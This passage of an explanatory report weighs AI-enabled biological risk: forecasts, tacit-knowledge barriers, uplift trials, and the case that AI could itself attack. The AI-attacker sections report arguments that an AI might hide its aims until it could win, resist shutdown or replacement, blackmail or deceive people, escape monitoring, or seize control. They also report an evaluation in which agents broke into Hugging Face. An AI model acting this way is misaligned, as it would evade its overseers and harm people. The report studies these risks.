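The yearly risk may now be lower than 1.5 per cent. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange does give 1 to 2 per cent for an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026, in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an interview recorded that January, and the interview's summary calls his figure consistent with the survey. But the institute's own follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a second survey, with 77 respondents, that began after o3 had matched the virologists. Its median for 2028 was 0.3 per cent, the same as the first survey's figure with no assumption about AI. The respondents were different and the question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks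 that did a trillion dollars of damage. Even so, if passing the test had multiplied the risk by five, the second survey's median should have shown some of the increase.

The second group seems to have cared more about what people could do in a laboratory. Their median estimate fell to 0.2 per cent when they learned that AI had given beginners no measurable advantage in a trial. They expected to raise it to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found a fivefold advantage, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the beginners with AI succeeded. Their estimates also included accidental releases, so the risk of a deliberate attack must be lower.

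### Small probabilities and large precautions

Righetti's model gives about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year from the more capable AI, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. An expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Nearly every year would have no extra deaths, but a very bad year could have millions. A precaution is worth having if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

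The survey's safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, that reduction prevents 850 expected deaths a year, worth about $7 billion at Righetti's implied value of a life. At Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it prevents more than 21,000. Many precautions cost far less than $7 billion a year. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models, according to Amodei.

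People can use sums like these to justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people also comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. Anyone who wants a bigger number can imagine a worse catastrophe. Amodei comes close to this when he discusses mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. In the worst case, they might destroy all life on Earth. He admits that such risks are obscure and may seem unlikely, but wants people to take them seriously because the consequences would be so large. Others think the worst cases distort the debate. In the podcast *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), the virologist Jason Kaelber explains why the danger is real but doesn't threaten civilisation.

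Even the more ordinary probabilities are uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly risk with the more capable AI is 0.15 to 13 per cent, though six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a similar median of 0.6 per cent. In the institute's second survey, the middle half of the initial answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts for a far worse event, an engineered germ that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity. The experts, of whom there were only 14, put the yearly risk up to 2030 at more than four times the superforecasters' figure. Past forecasts have also been more alarming than what followed. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, but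 no biological or nuclear attack with mass casualties followed.

These are reasons to distrust any single total, but they don't show that the right figure is zero. The calculation also justifies fewer precautions than it seems to if people count both how much a rule would reduce the risk and what harm the rule itself would do. Inglesby expects AI in the life sciences to be 98 or 99 per cent good if governments get it right, so a rule that delayed new vaccines could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Safeguards aimed narrowly at help with weapons are much easier to justify on this basis than a ban on AI in biology would be.

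Amodei rejects the idea that "no action is too extreme" when humanity is at stake, because he thinks it produces a backlash. He wants limited rules now and stronger ones if the evidence of danger becomes more concrete. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he asked the council for an agreement that AI must not build biological weapons. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that worries about controlling AI didn't justify new global governance.

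Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layered defences in place before the ability to make AI-enabled bioweapons becomes undeniable, because the proof might be an epidemic. Panjabi proposes deciding beforehand which evidence should set off which action. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Officials had already chosen sustained spread between people as their trigger, and hospital data showed no sign of it, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president. One of his triggers for AI is evidence that someone without advanced training has used a model to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement.

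## The case that the main obstacles lie outside the AI model

Many sceptics accept that language models can answer hard questions about biology, but doubt that a lack of answers stopped people from making weapons. They argue that most of the relevant information was already public, and that weapons programmes failed because they lacked hands-on skill, materials and good organisation, which are harder to get in secret. Few people want to kill strangers on a vast scale, and fewer would work at it for years. If the sceptics are right, even a much better model wouldn't make an attack much more likely.

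### Tacit knowledge in past weapons programmes

The argument rests mainly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, gives an example from physics in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such good measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists suspected them of making up the numbers. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed how it was done. The sapphire hung from a thread, which the Soviets greased with oil from their own skin instead of animal grease. Even after this demonstration, the British took about a year to match the results.

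A model that had read about the trick could pass it on, because it fits in a sentence, but the model could not pass on the year of practice. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It classes undocumented tips as "weak" tacit knowledge and predicts that AI assistants will spread them, along with "communal" knowledge, which comes from combining several specialities. It predicts that AI will help little with "somatic" knowledge, such as the muscle memory of handling laboratory instruments.

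Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and the security scholar Kathleen Vogel interviewed people who had worked on the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes. One new Soviet institute recruited leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with teachers from an older weapons institute. The Americans had nobody to learn from and said it took them about two decades. In another Soviet case, an institute received a sample and 400 pages of documents for an anthrax weapon that a different institute had designed. Its staff tried for two years to make the weapon and failed. Even with the designers' help, they needed three more years, and the weapon they produced differed from the original.

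Written instructions are not enough, partly because microbes are alive and respond to small differences in handling and surroundings that nobody has recorded. Vogel found the same problem in civilian research. In the early 2000s a New York laboratory synthesised a poliovirus, and some people feared its published account was a blueprint for terrorists. A visiting Belgian researcher spent about a year there learning one seemingly simple step, then couldn't repeat it after returning home. Experts can easily forget such difficulties. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could do their old job, they said it would be easy, then changed their minds as they talked through each stage.

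*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that even a group with the right information and experts may fail, because success also depends on management and organisation. Secrecy damages both. Managers of a covert programme keep their scientists apart, so someone with a problem may never meet the colleague who could solve it. They also value loyalty over competence. Iraq replaced capable scientists with government loyalists, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

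This history may overstate how hard a terrorist's job would be. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) collects reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book on the subject. In it, the political scientist Jacques Hymans objects that the book never defines success. The superpowers wanted dependable battlefield weapons, which is a higher standard than killing many people. Hymans says the anthrax that leaked from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Yet according to the book, the Soviets didn't begin large-scale testing of their anthrax weapon until the late 1980s. Hymans is right that a programme can fail as a military project and still be extremely dangerous, although no terrorist group has had anything like the Soviet facilities.

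Biologists and social scientists were arguing about this long before chatbots. Gronvall (2017), in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, argued that the necessary knowledge, materials and technology were already easy to find worldwide, and that the skills were largely the same as in ordinary medicine and agriculture. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, took the opposite view. They checked six influential policy reports on biosecurity and synthetic biology (the attempt to make living things easier to engineer) and found that none used the term "tacit knowledge". They suspect the subject was awkward for everyone involved, because scientists had promised to make biology easy and security officials had based their warnings on that promise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls similar alarm about the gene-editing tool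 CRISPR, which scientists were still learning to use a decade later.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with sarin but failed with biological weapons. Amodei thinks the cult had the motive but lacked the expertise, which AI could now supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that its staff had little relevant expertise, but thinks the cult also had problems that no amount of information would have solved. Its leaders put loyalty and secrecy first. When they moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security, they lost some of the practical skill their staff had built up.

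The same facts fit both accounts, because Aum lacked several things at once. A good model could have answered questions when the cult's staff had nobody to ask. It might also have made secrecy less of a handicap, since someone who can consult a model needs to trust fewer colleagues. But it couldn't have given them hands-on skill or made frightened subordinates honest about their failures. Aum is a single case from three decades ago, so we can't tell from it which deficiency was decisive.

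The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American talk about how easy these weapons were was a trick to waste terrorists' time. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that his group had considered biological weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them". Eden and colleagues discuss both remarks, which suggest that exaggerated warnings can do harm by giving people the idea of seeking such weapons. One of the reviewers, Alexander Montgomery, wonders whether it might be better to let these groups waste their efforts on weapons that won't work.

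### Materials, motive and patience

An attacker has to get past every obstacle, so the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances of getting past each one. Suppose someone has a 40 per cent chance of finding the knowledge they need, and a 10 per cent chance each of acquiring the practical skill, getting the materials and staying hidden. Their overall chance is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,500. If AI raises the chance of finding the knowledge to 80 per cent, the overall chance doubles, but only to 1 in 1,250. If the person already had a 90 per cent chance of finding the knowledge online, even a perfect source of information could raise their overall chance by only about a ninth.

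So the existence of other obstacles is not enough to support the sceptics' case. Either knowledge must already have been plentiful, or AI must not reduce the other obstacles. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, disputes the second assumption. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials less of an obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people overcome shortages of both.

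Motive is harder to estimate. Philip Egert, another of the reviewers, points out that terrorists compare methods, and asks why a group would spend years on a weapon that might not work when simpler attacks bring quick results and publicity. That is a good reason to expect few attempts by organised groups, but it applies less to someone who specifically wants to start a pandemic. Some people are at least exploring biological weapons. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, reports that Anthropic recently described five cases of people using Claude for work related to such weapons, and that it banned their accounts. Jetelina stresses that the AI had only helped people acquire knowledge faster, and that someone would still have had to do the physical work.

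### The 2024 reviews and what has changed since

In 2024 the published evidence favoured the sceptics. *Risks of AIxBio* (January 2024), a short paper by staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), argued that language models added little risk because they offered no information beyond what was on the internet and could not provide the long hands-on training the work requires. The danger the staff saw was that a chatbot might convince amateurs they knew everything they needed. The paper did not necessarily represent the commission's official position.

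Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reached a similar conclusion that December. They found four studies of whether language models helped people plan an attack. The earliest, the 2023 classroom exercise, had no comparison group. The other three compared people using AI with people using only the internet, and none reported a clear, statistically significant advantage for AI. Peppin and colleagues also complained that researchers had tested access to information, an early step in a long process, without examining how it affected the later steps. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials.

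These findings were weaker than they sounded. A small study can miss a real effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is zero. The figure of 30,000 can also be read as a reason for concern, because the smaller the group of capable people, the fewer newcomers it takes to double it. Peppin and colleagues themselves said it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the risk and called for repeated checks as models improved. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, drew a firmer conclusion in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), which treated that year's findings as a lesson about the dangers of regulating too early.

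The models have since improved a great deal, and the claim that they only repeat the internet is now hard to defend. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Its questions were meant to be obscure to anyone who hadn't worked in the field or tried the procedures. An expert with a doctorate at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent. Every model OpenAI tested did better, though none beat the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus. These results and the models' later scores on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be written down. They don't show that a beginner could use it, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than noticing a problem at the bench.

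Official and expert opinion has also shifted, but only partly. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) still called present risks low, while warning that both fields were changing fast. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January on a workshop where several participants said that language models could make biological knowledge and problem-solving available to more people, including malicious ones. NSCEB officials attended, but the federation didn't identify in its summary who held that view. In September, Jetelina still listed it as an open question how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

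### The RAND reply

Brent and McKelvey make the most direct attack on the sceptical case in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in December 2025. They think that people overrate the tacit-knowledge barrier, and that safety assessments relying on it create a "false sense of security". OpenAI relied on this barrier in its 2024 assessment of its o1 models. According to Peppin and colleagues, the company reasoned that the models couldn't enable non-experts to create a biological threat because the work needs hands-on skills that a model can't replace.

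Brent and McKelvey's main historical comparison is with the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed Oslo in 2011. He carried out complicated chemical work to make his explosive, which they take as evidence that a determined person can succeed without the apprenticeship that theorists of tacit knowledge consider essential. They used this case and past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses to list what makes a technical project succeed, and they think a language model can put everything on the list into words. They questioned three models from 2024 about a test task in virology and judged the guidance accurate. One of the models, Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight, so nobody can withdraw it.

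The comparison is good evidence that a lone attacker can be patient and careful enough, but it is weaker evidence about biological weapons. Chemicals behave much the same way each time, whereas a living agent can change and may react to conditions that the person handling it hasn't noticed. Aum Shinrikyo is a closer comparison because it attempted both chemical and biological weapons under the same secrecy, and it killed people with a chemical but failed with germs. The Norwegian case was also an attack that succeeded, and a fair estimate of how often lone bombers succeed would have to count those who gave up or injured only themselves.

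The conversations with the models have a similar limitation. Brent and McKelvey assessed the text, and a sceptic can reply that the Soviet institute had 400 pages of text and still failed. But a user can ask a model what went wrong and what to try next, which isn't possible with a document. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds that a beginner may not realise that anything has gone wrong, or know at which stage it did. When the interviewer asked about an AI assistant that could look at a sample and judge its condition, she doubted that a machine could capture that sort of knowledge.

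Some evidence goes against her on the general point. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), which is not about weapons, found that models could infer the unstated rules behind experts' decisions and express them as steps for novices. But the method needs records of what experts did, and it deals with decisions, not manual skill.

Brent and McKelvey are right that a company shouldn't declare a model safe just because laboratory work involves tacit knowledge. Nobody knows how much of that knowledge models can already convey, and the amount is probably growing. But Brent and McKelvey haven't shown that tacit knowledge is no longer a barrier, and a laboratory trial in which AI gave beginners no measurable advantage is some evidence that it still is. They want better tests, based on the elements of success they list, and accept that tests alone may not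 prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether the worry has weakened safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think the attention to speculative dangers has itself done damage. In traditional safety engineering, a society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers must then show that a particular system stays within that limit in a particular use. Under the strictest grade the paper describes, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead test models for broad "capabilities" and promise that the models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the phrase or attaching a number to it. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism".

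Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military AI, not biological weapons. They argue that AI is a support or automation function, not itself a weapon, and that officials who accept general capability tests may approve unreliable systems for choosing targets, where mistakes kill people now. Their example is a US Defense Department task force that evaluated language models by their capabilities instead of applying established military standards. This shows that some officials have adopted capability tests, but not that they did so because they feared AI-enabled weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West also blame the desire to beat China, which could have led officials to the same approach even if no one had worried about a pandemic.

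Someone who defends the assessments could reply that reliability tests look for ways a system might fail, but a model that helps a poisoner is working as its user wants, so testers have to find out what it can do. Older industries plan for attackers as well as faults. Nuclear regulators, for example, specify the kind of assault a power station must withstand. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that combining capability tests with systematic safety methods can be useful, and a government could require both.

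Their demand for an explicit limit is reasonable, and one can be tried out. They recommend the methods of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people and a far stricter target for designers. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 1.5 per cent if AI matched top virologists. Spread over the world's population, that is about 0.2 expected deaths per million people a year, well under Starr's ceiling but over the design target. Averaging this way also makes one pandemic equivalent to many scattered accidents with the same total deaths. Starr thought the public should have a say in whether to treat them as equivalent. No government has yet set an explicit limit of this kind for AI.

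## The case that AI itself could become the attacker

So far the attacker has been a person, who may lack skill, materials or patience. Some researchers worry more about an AI system attacking without any human directing it. They expect AI systems to exceed people in most of the abilities that bring power, such as science, planning and persuasion. They also think that training doesn't reliably give these systems the aims their developers intend, and that gaining resources and avoiding being stopped would help a system achieve almost any aim. They conclude that a capable enough system could succeed despite human opposition.

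Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make the starkest version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think disaster is the default result of building superhuman AI with present methods. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is more guarded. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues treat the likelihood as unknown but consider the possible harm extreme enough to justify precaution.

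The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. An overall chance of 90 per cent requires roughly 97 per cent for each premise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to set these probabilities, and that people who quote a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

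### Whether AI will surpass people

MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, within a year programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can build larger systems by connecting more chips. AI systems can also help design their successors, so each advance could speed up the next.

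By late 2026 AI models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results undermine a common objection from 2025, that progress had slowed. A commentary from Brookings said there was no sign of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023, and reported that many researchers didn't expect human-level general AI to come from systems that predict the next word.

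The best evidence of AI's abilities comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and a model can practise endlessly. An AI attacker would depend more on persuasion, political judgement and the ability to run a secret operation for years, which nobody can measure nearly as well.

### Whether training produces the intended aims

Developers train an AI system with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers slightly, over and over, until the system gives good answers. They don't write its aims into it line by line, and they can run the process without understanding what the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to growing a plant, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

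Yudkowsky and Soares also draw on evolution. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but their descendants inherited a taste for sweetness rather than for energy itself, and later invented sweeteners that contain no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that this small mismatch grew large once people had better technology. An AI that developers trained to win human approval might likewise pursue something that merely accompanied approval during training.

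Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that the system satisfies its letter but not its spirit, as people do when they exploit a legal loophole. Or they may specify it well, but the system learns a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training but not afterwards. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio adds that models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals of their own. Developers then reward them for pleasing human raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive.

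Evolution is an imperfect comparison, because developers can test a model, find out what went wrong and train it again. Present models also mostly do what people ask. MIRI replies that tests on a system with no chance of seizing power can't show how it would behave if it had one.

That is a sound reason not to treat good behaviour as proof of safety, but it also means that hardly any observation could count against the theory. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is one of the critiques of the book listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. An imperfect aim also need not be lethal. People have a taste for sugar that is bad for their health, but most still feed their children properly. MIRI needs the stronger claim that nearly any error in a very powerful system's aims would be fatal, and whether that is true depends on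 what the system would do to achieve its aims.

### Why almost any aim could lead to conflict

The chess program Stockfish captures pieces and limits its opponent's moves because doing so helps it win, not because it has feelings about the opponent. MIRI expects any AI that can finish long, complicated projects to be equally persistent, since a system that gave up at every obstacle would finish few of them. People who try to switch the system off or retrain it are obstacles too. Bengio describes staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it as "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". None of this requires hatred, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to people destroying orangutans' forests because they want the land.

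Bengio and colleagues reason that a system weaker than its overseers would do best to hide its aims and behave well until it could win. If it learned that a newer version was about to replace it, it might act early, even with poor odds.

One objection is that an agent with a modest aim, such as booking a flight, has little use for resources like a power station. Developers can also limit what a system knows, what it can do and how far ahead it plans, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. But companies compete to sell agents that work alone for longer on wider tasks, so developers would have to keep these limits in place despite commercial pressure.

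Bengio's answer is to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. A "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing goals, and could check the actions that other systems propose. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "now very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. In July his non-profit, LawZero, announced a mathematical framework for such a system in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). However, Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, following its answer and reporting the result. MIRI agrees that safer designs are possible in principle but regards them as a distant hope.

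Other optimists appeal to the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker partner. MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. The principle shows only that trade can be better than no trade, not that it is better than taking what the other side has. Bengio and colleagues think a bargain with an AI would last only while the AI couldn't be sure of winning a fight.

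### Whether an AI system could win

As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do, and so do about two centuries of thinking every week. It concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer.

Such a system could start without a body or a weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it could pay, persuade or blackmail people to act for it. They point to a language model with an account on the social network X that acquired more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its audience. Bengio and colleagues add that it might hack critical infrastructure or covertly influence political leaders. A system that controlled enough of what people depend on might achieve its goals without killing many of them, so a weapon of mass destruction would be only one of the means it could use.

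Sceptics can reply that intelligence isn't the same as power. Brilliant people seldom rule countries, and while chess players start with equal forces, people in a real conflict with AI would start with nearly all the resources, including the power stations and the computers that the AI runs on. MIRI responds that the real world offers far more possible moves than a chessboard, which helps the cleverer side. It also thinks a hidden adversary could prepare many attempts and would need only one to work.

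That last point assumes that failures don't give the system away. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of exposing the system for good. Two attempts would give it just under a 9 per cent chance of success. Even if it kept trying until it succeeded or was exposed, its overall chance of success would be only 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent. A more capable system would be more likely to succeed and less likely to be exposed on each attempt, but better monitoring would raise the chance of exposure again.

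Defenders would also need to know how to respond once they had noticed an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise about a "robot insurgency". The participants' priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis.

### RAND's study of human extinction

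In 2025, another RAND team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, examined whether AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, summarised the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested this against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

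Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely dispersed. The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but very difficult to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population, so the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but a vast, concealed release of much more potent greenhouse gases might leave none.

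The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

Vermeer calls each scenario "immensely challenging" but accepts that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes shutting AI development down, because that would give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He prefers better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the gases and research on AI safety. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the study's conclusion that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but could cause considerable devastation if people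 gave it enough access and authority.

Extinction is a very demanding test, because an AI could fall far short of it and still take control permanently. Conquerors have rarely needed to kill a whole population to rule it. MIRI would also dispute the first item on RAND's list. It thinks a superintelligent system could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of building machinery, without aiming to kill people, and that such a system would invent its own methods. RAND studied dangers that people already understand, so its study can't rule out unknown inventions, but nobody can check claims about them either. RAND's list is more useful as a guide to what an AI should never have than as an estimate of the odds of extinction.

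### An AI attacker with a biological weapon

An AI with all the abilities on RAND's list would be harder to defend against than a human attacker with AI help, because many of the reasons to expect few human attacks would not apply to it. It can't catch the disease it releases, as a terrorist can, and it doesn't get bored after months of work or fear prison. Few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use it, but a single AI system could have both and run as many copies. An AI could also keep working against the people trying to contain the outbreak, whereas a human attacker may have no further role after the release.

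If the AI is less capable, a human attacker may be more dangerous than the AI itself. A person can do physical work directly, but an AI without capable robots would have to hire or deceive people to do it, and any of them might become suspicious. It would also face the practical obstacles that sceptics describe. If it still needed people to run power stations and make chips, killing them would endanger it too. A developer can record what its own system does and shut it down, but can't watch somebody who runs an open-weight model at home.

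The two threats also differ in likelihood. Some people want to kill strangers in large numbers, but an AI with a settled aim of mass killing is still hypothetical. A capable model is enough to make such a person more dangerous, and one may arrive well before a model that could plan and survive on its own. Human attackers could therefore be the more urgent problem, even if an AI attacker would be worse.

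### Whether safety work could make the danger worse

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne construct an argument against safety research that starts from the fear of an AI attacker. Most people with that fear want more safety research. The three imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so anyone who gives it to her makes the fall worse.

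The three philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI. They assume that a safety failure will certainly occur, and define one as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the result to be. Safety measures delay the first failure until the AI is more powerful. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse, so nobody should take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge defenders of safety work to decide which premise to reject.

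Cappelen and colleagues dispute the optimistic view that failure is not certain. They argue that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which causing damage does not. Even if AI strengthened both defence and attack, a temporary imbalance between them could allow a disaster. Other optimists accept that failure will come but hope to limit the damage. A third group considers what would follow the first failure, such as what people would learn from it.

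The argument is stronger than it looks. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million. If the early failure is certain without safety work, then safety work that delays failure lowers expected deaths only if it also cuts the chance of the later failure below 1 per cent.

But this calculation counts only one failure. If developers continued after the first 10,000 deaths, the larger disaster could still follow, just as a climber who falls from four feet can start climbing again. Withholding safety measures helps only if the early disaster persuades people to stop or teaches them how to prevent the next one, and it is a terrible way to achieve either. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide.

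### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI as a separate species that determines its own future. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to be large but to take decades, and they think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

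They separate new methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. Methods can improve quickly while products and their use lag behind. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

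Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to MIRI's examples from games. A program can teach itself chess in hours because its mistakes do no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. To master politics or war, an AI would have to learn in the real world, where practice is just as slow and mistakes are just as dangerous.

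The progress of 2026 doesn't refute this view. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, and a mathematical proof needs no factory or clinical trial. The July break-in at Hugging Face counts more against their assumption that the risks come mainly from deploying AI and not from developing it. The OpenAI agents responsible were taking part in an evaluation, so slow adoption by businesses offered no protection. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Bengio wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. The break-in shows that an agent can harm outsiders before it is sold, but one incident doesn't establish that humanity is losing control.

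The slow pace of physical work protects people better than slow adoption by customers does. A misaligned system would need laboratories, factories and suppliers like any other attacker, and even MIRI accepts that faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments in proportion. This delay protects people much better against a biological attack than against one carried out entirely on computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to make societies more resilient, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. MIRI thinks humanity probably would not survive waiting to find out. The two sides are partly discussing different periods, though. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's but short of superintelligence, and say they don't know what would come after it, while MIRI's argument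 is mostly about that later period.

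## Whether AI helps beginners: trials with human participants

Researchers can test by experiment whether a chatbot helps untrained people do skilled biology, though not whether a superintelligent system would turn against people. They recruit beginners, give half of them AI and compare the results. The largest laboratory trial of this kind found no measurable advantage from AI on its main test, while a trial with computer-based tasks found a large one. Both trials used models from 2025.

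### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial has at least two groups. The comparison group can use the internet, and the other group can use the internet and AI, so the difference between their results measures uplift. Ideally, researchers assign participants to groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may be more able or more determined to begin with. Keeping the comparison group away from AI takes some effort now that search engines put AI summaries above their results. Some researchers block AI tools on the network, while others rely on participants to follow the rules.

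Trials define "beginner" differently. Some recruit people who never studied science, and others recruit mostly science undergraduates. Someone who knows a little biology can ask a model better questions and is more likely to notice bad answers, so results from one group may not hold for the other.

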